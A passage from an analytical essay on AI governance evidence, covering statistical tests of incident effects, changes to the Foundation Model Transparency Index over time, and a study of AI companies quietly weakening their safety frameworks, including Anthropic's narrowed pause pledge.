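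Abraham and colleagues therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. In the common form of this method, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold is 0.05/17 (about 0.003) for the smallest, twice that for the second, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is below its own threshold, then declares that result and all those ranked before it significant.

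The correction can also be applied by adjusting the p-values. Each p-value is multiplied by 17, divided by its rank, and then lowered to match any weaker result that has a smaller adjusted value. This is why all seven events that the paper lists individually have an adjusted p-value of 0.705, although the changes ranged from a fall of 1.17 standard deviations to a rise of 1.97.

The null result is weak evidence that the events had no effect, because the test could hardly have detected one. The database recorded no incidents in 57% of months and never more than four in a month. The average was about 0.6 a month, with a variance of 0.75. With that much variation, two six-month periods would have to differ by about 1.1 incidents a month to be significant even on the uncorrected test. That is nearly twice the average rate, so incidents could have stopped completely after a typical event without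 producing a significant result.

Some of the comparisons also measured the wrong thing. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and the company suspended testing within nine days. The crash and the suspension have identical results, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, because the method compares the same months for both. When the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, measured risk rose because journalists were writing more about its cars, even though its collisions reported to California's motor vehicle department fell to almost zero.

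California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days, so its records measure accidents better than news stories do. The correlation between monthly collision reports and monthly news stories was only 0.12. Abraham and colleagues suggest that they found no effect because companies respond to a fatal crash so quickly that the shock and the response cancel out within the same six months. Uber's case fits this explanation, but a news measure with so many zeros and such a weak link to real collisions would show no effect whether or not companies responded quickly.

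### Transparency scores and the questions behind them

Researchers can also track companies by repeatedly scoring how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this with 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company says how much computing power it used to train its main model. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Main change in method |
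|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New indicators, and researchers gathered the information for six companies |

Read alone, the averages suggest that companies became much more open in 2024 and then gave up most of the gain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the change since 2024 as a decline in transparency. The rise in 2024 was at least partly real, because companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, but only after the Index team asked them to submit reports. The rise therefore shows that companies will disclose more when someone asks and publishes a ranking. It isn't evidence that they reacted to an incident.

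The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the questions changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field developed. The 2025 edition added questions on topics such as water use, internal organisation and whistleblower protection, and merged or removed many old ones. Suppose a company meets 50 of 100 indicators, and the editors then replace 20 of the 100. If the company had met 12 of the old 20 and meets only 4 of the new ones, its score drops to 42 even though it publishes the same information as before.

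The 2025 average also depends on which companies were included. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each, and without them the average would have been about 46. Comparing only companies scored in both years removes this problem, and six of them still scored lower in 2025: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. The new questions can explain part of these falls. Anthropic had also submitted its own report in 2024, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to look for the information themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so Anthropic could have lost 5 points without becoming more secretive.

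Comparing answers to the same question across years gives the best evidence of a decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, even though its total score of 66 was far above the 25 it received in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives each company's result on every indicator, so researchers could recalculate the trend using only the questions that stayed the same. An index built to track this trend would also separate disclosures about incidents from unrelated matters such as water use, since a company can be open about one but not the other.

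### Promises that companies rewrite

AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. An audit of these commitments that relies on what companies publish has the same weakness as a transparency score. A company that keeps eight of ten commitments but publishes evidence for only four would score 40%. Publishing evidence for seven the next year would raise its score to 70% without any change in its conduct.

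The promises can also change between audits. After the Seoul summit, twelve developers published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find and compared successive versions, commitment by commitment. He then checked whether the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, disclosed the change.

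Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions for which a company had published an account and he had calculated a rate. The published accounts clearly identified 140 of these changes, mentioned 134 only vaguely, for example by saying that procedures had changed, and left out 118. The share of undisclosed changes is therefore 30% if vague mentions count as disclosure and 64% if they don't.

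Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", though DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access. It made this optional and did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its changelog.

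Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, including four that xAI made without giving any account of them, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48% of all material changes, so the frameworks lost and gained commitments at roughly similar rates. Companies were less open about the losses, failing to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments in their accounts, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

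These figures depend on many judgements about wording. Claude, whose maker is one of the companies studied, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The models' codes often differed from the final codes on whether an account contained a clear or only a vague announcement of a change, which affects the 64% more than the 30%.

Zhu's comparison also provides a rough test of California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but a company can comply without listing every change, as long as it explains why it changed its framework.

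### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The largest revision Zhu examined came in February 2026, when Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause so that it applied only when the company had a significant lead over its rivals.

Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. In its account of the revision, Anthropic clearly identified 28 of the changes, mentioned 31 vaguely and left out 27. It didn't mention, for example, that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for most revisions of the policy, but not for this one.

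Anthropic was more open about the general direction of the changes. The account explained at length why the company was loosening its unilateral commitments, which include a pledge to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic was therefore fairly candid about weakening its most important promise and less candid about many smaller changes, a difference that a single candour score would hide.

The new condition also fits Bicchieri's model of two laboratories, in which the worst result for either is to hold back alone. Anthropic had promised to do that if necessary, but now it would hold back only if it was in a strong position. No public incident had forced the change, which came five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Later in 2026, under the weaker pledge, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, although anyone reading only its written policy would have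 concluded that it had become less willing to stop.
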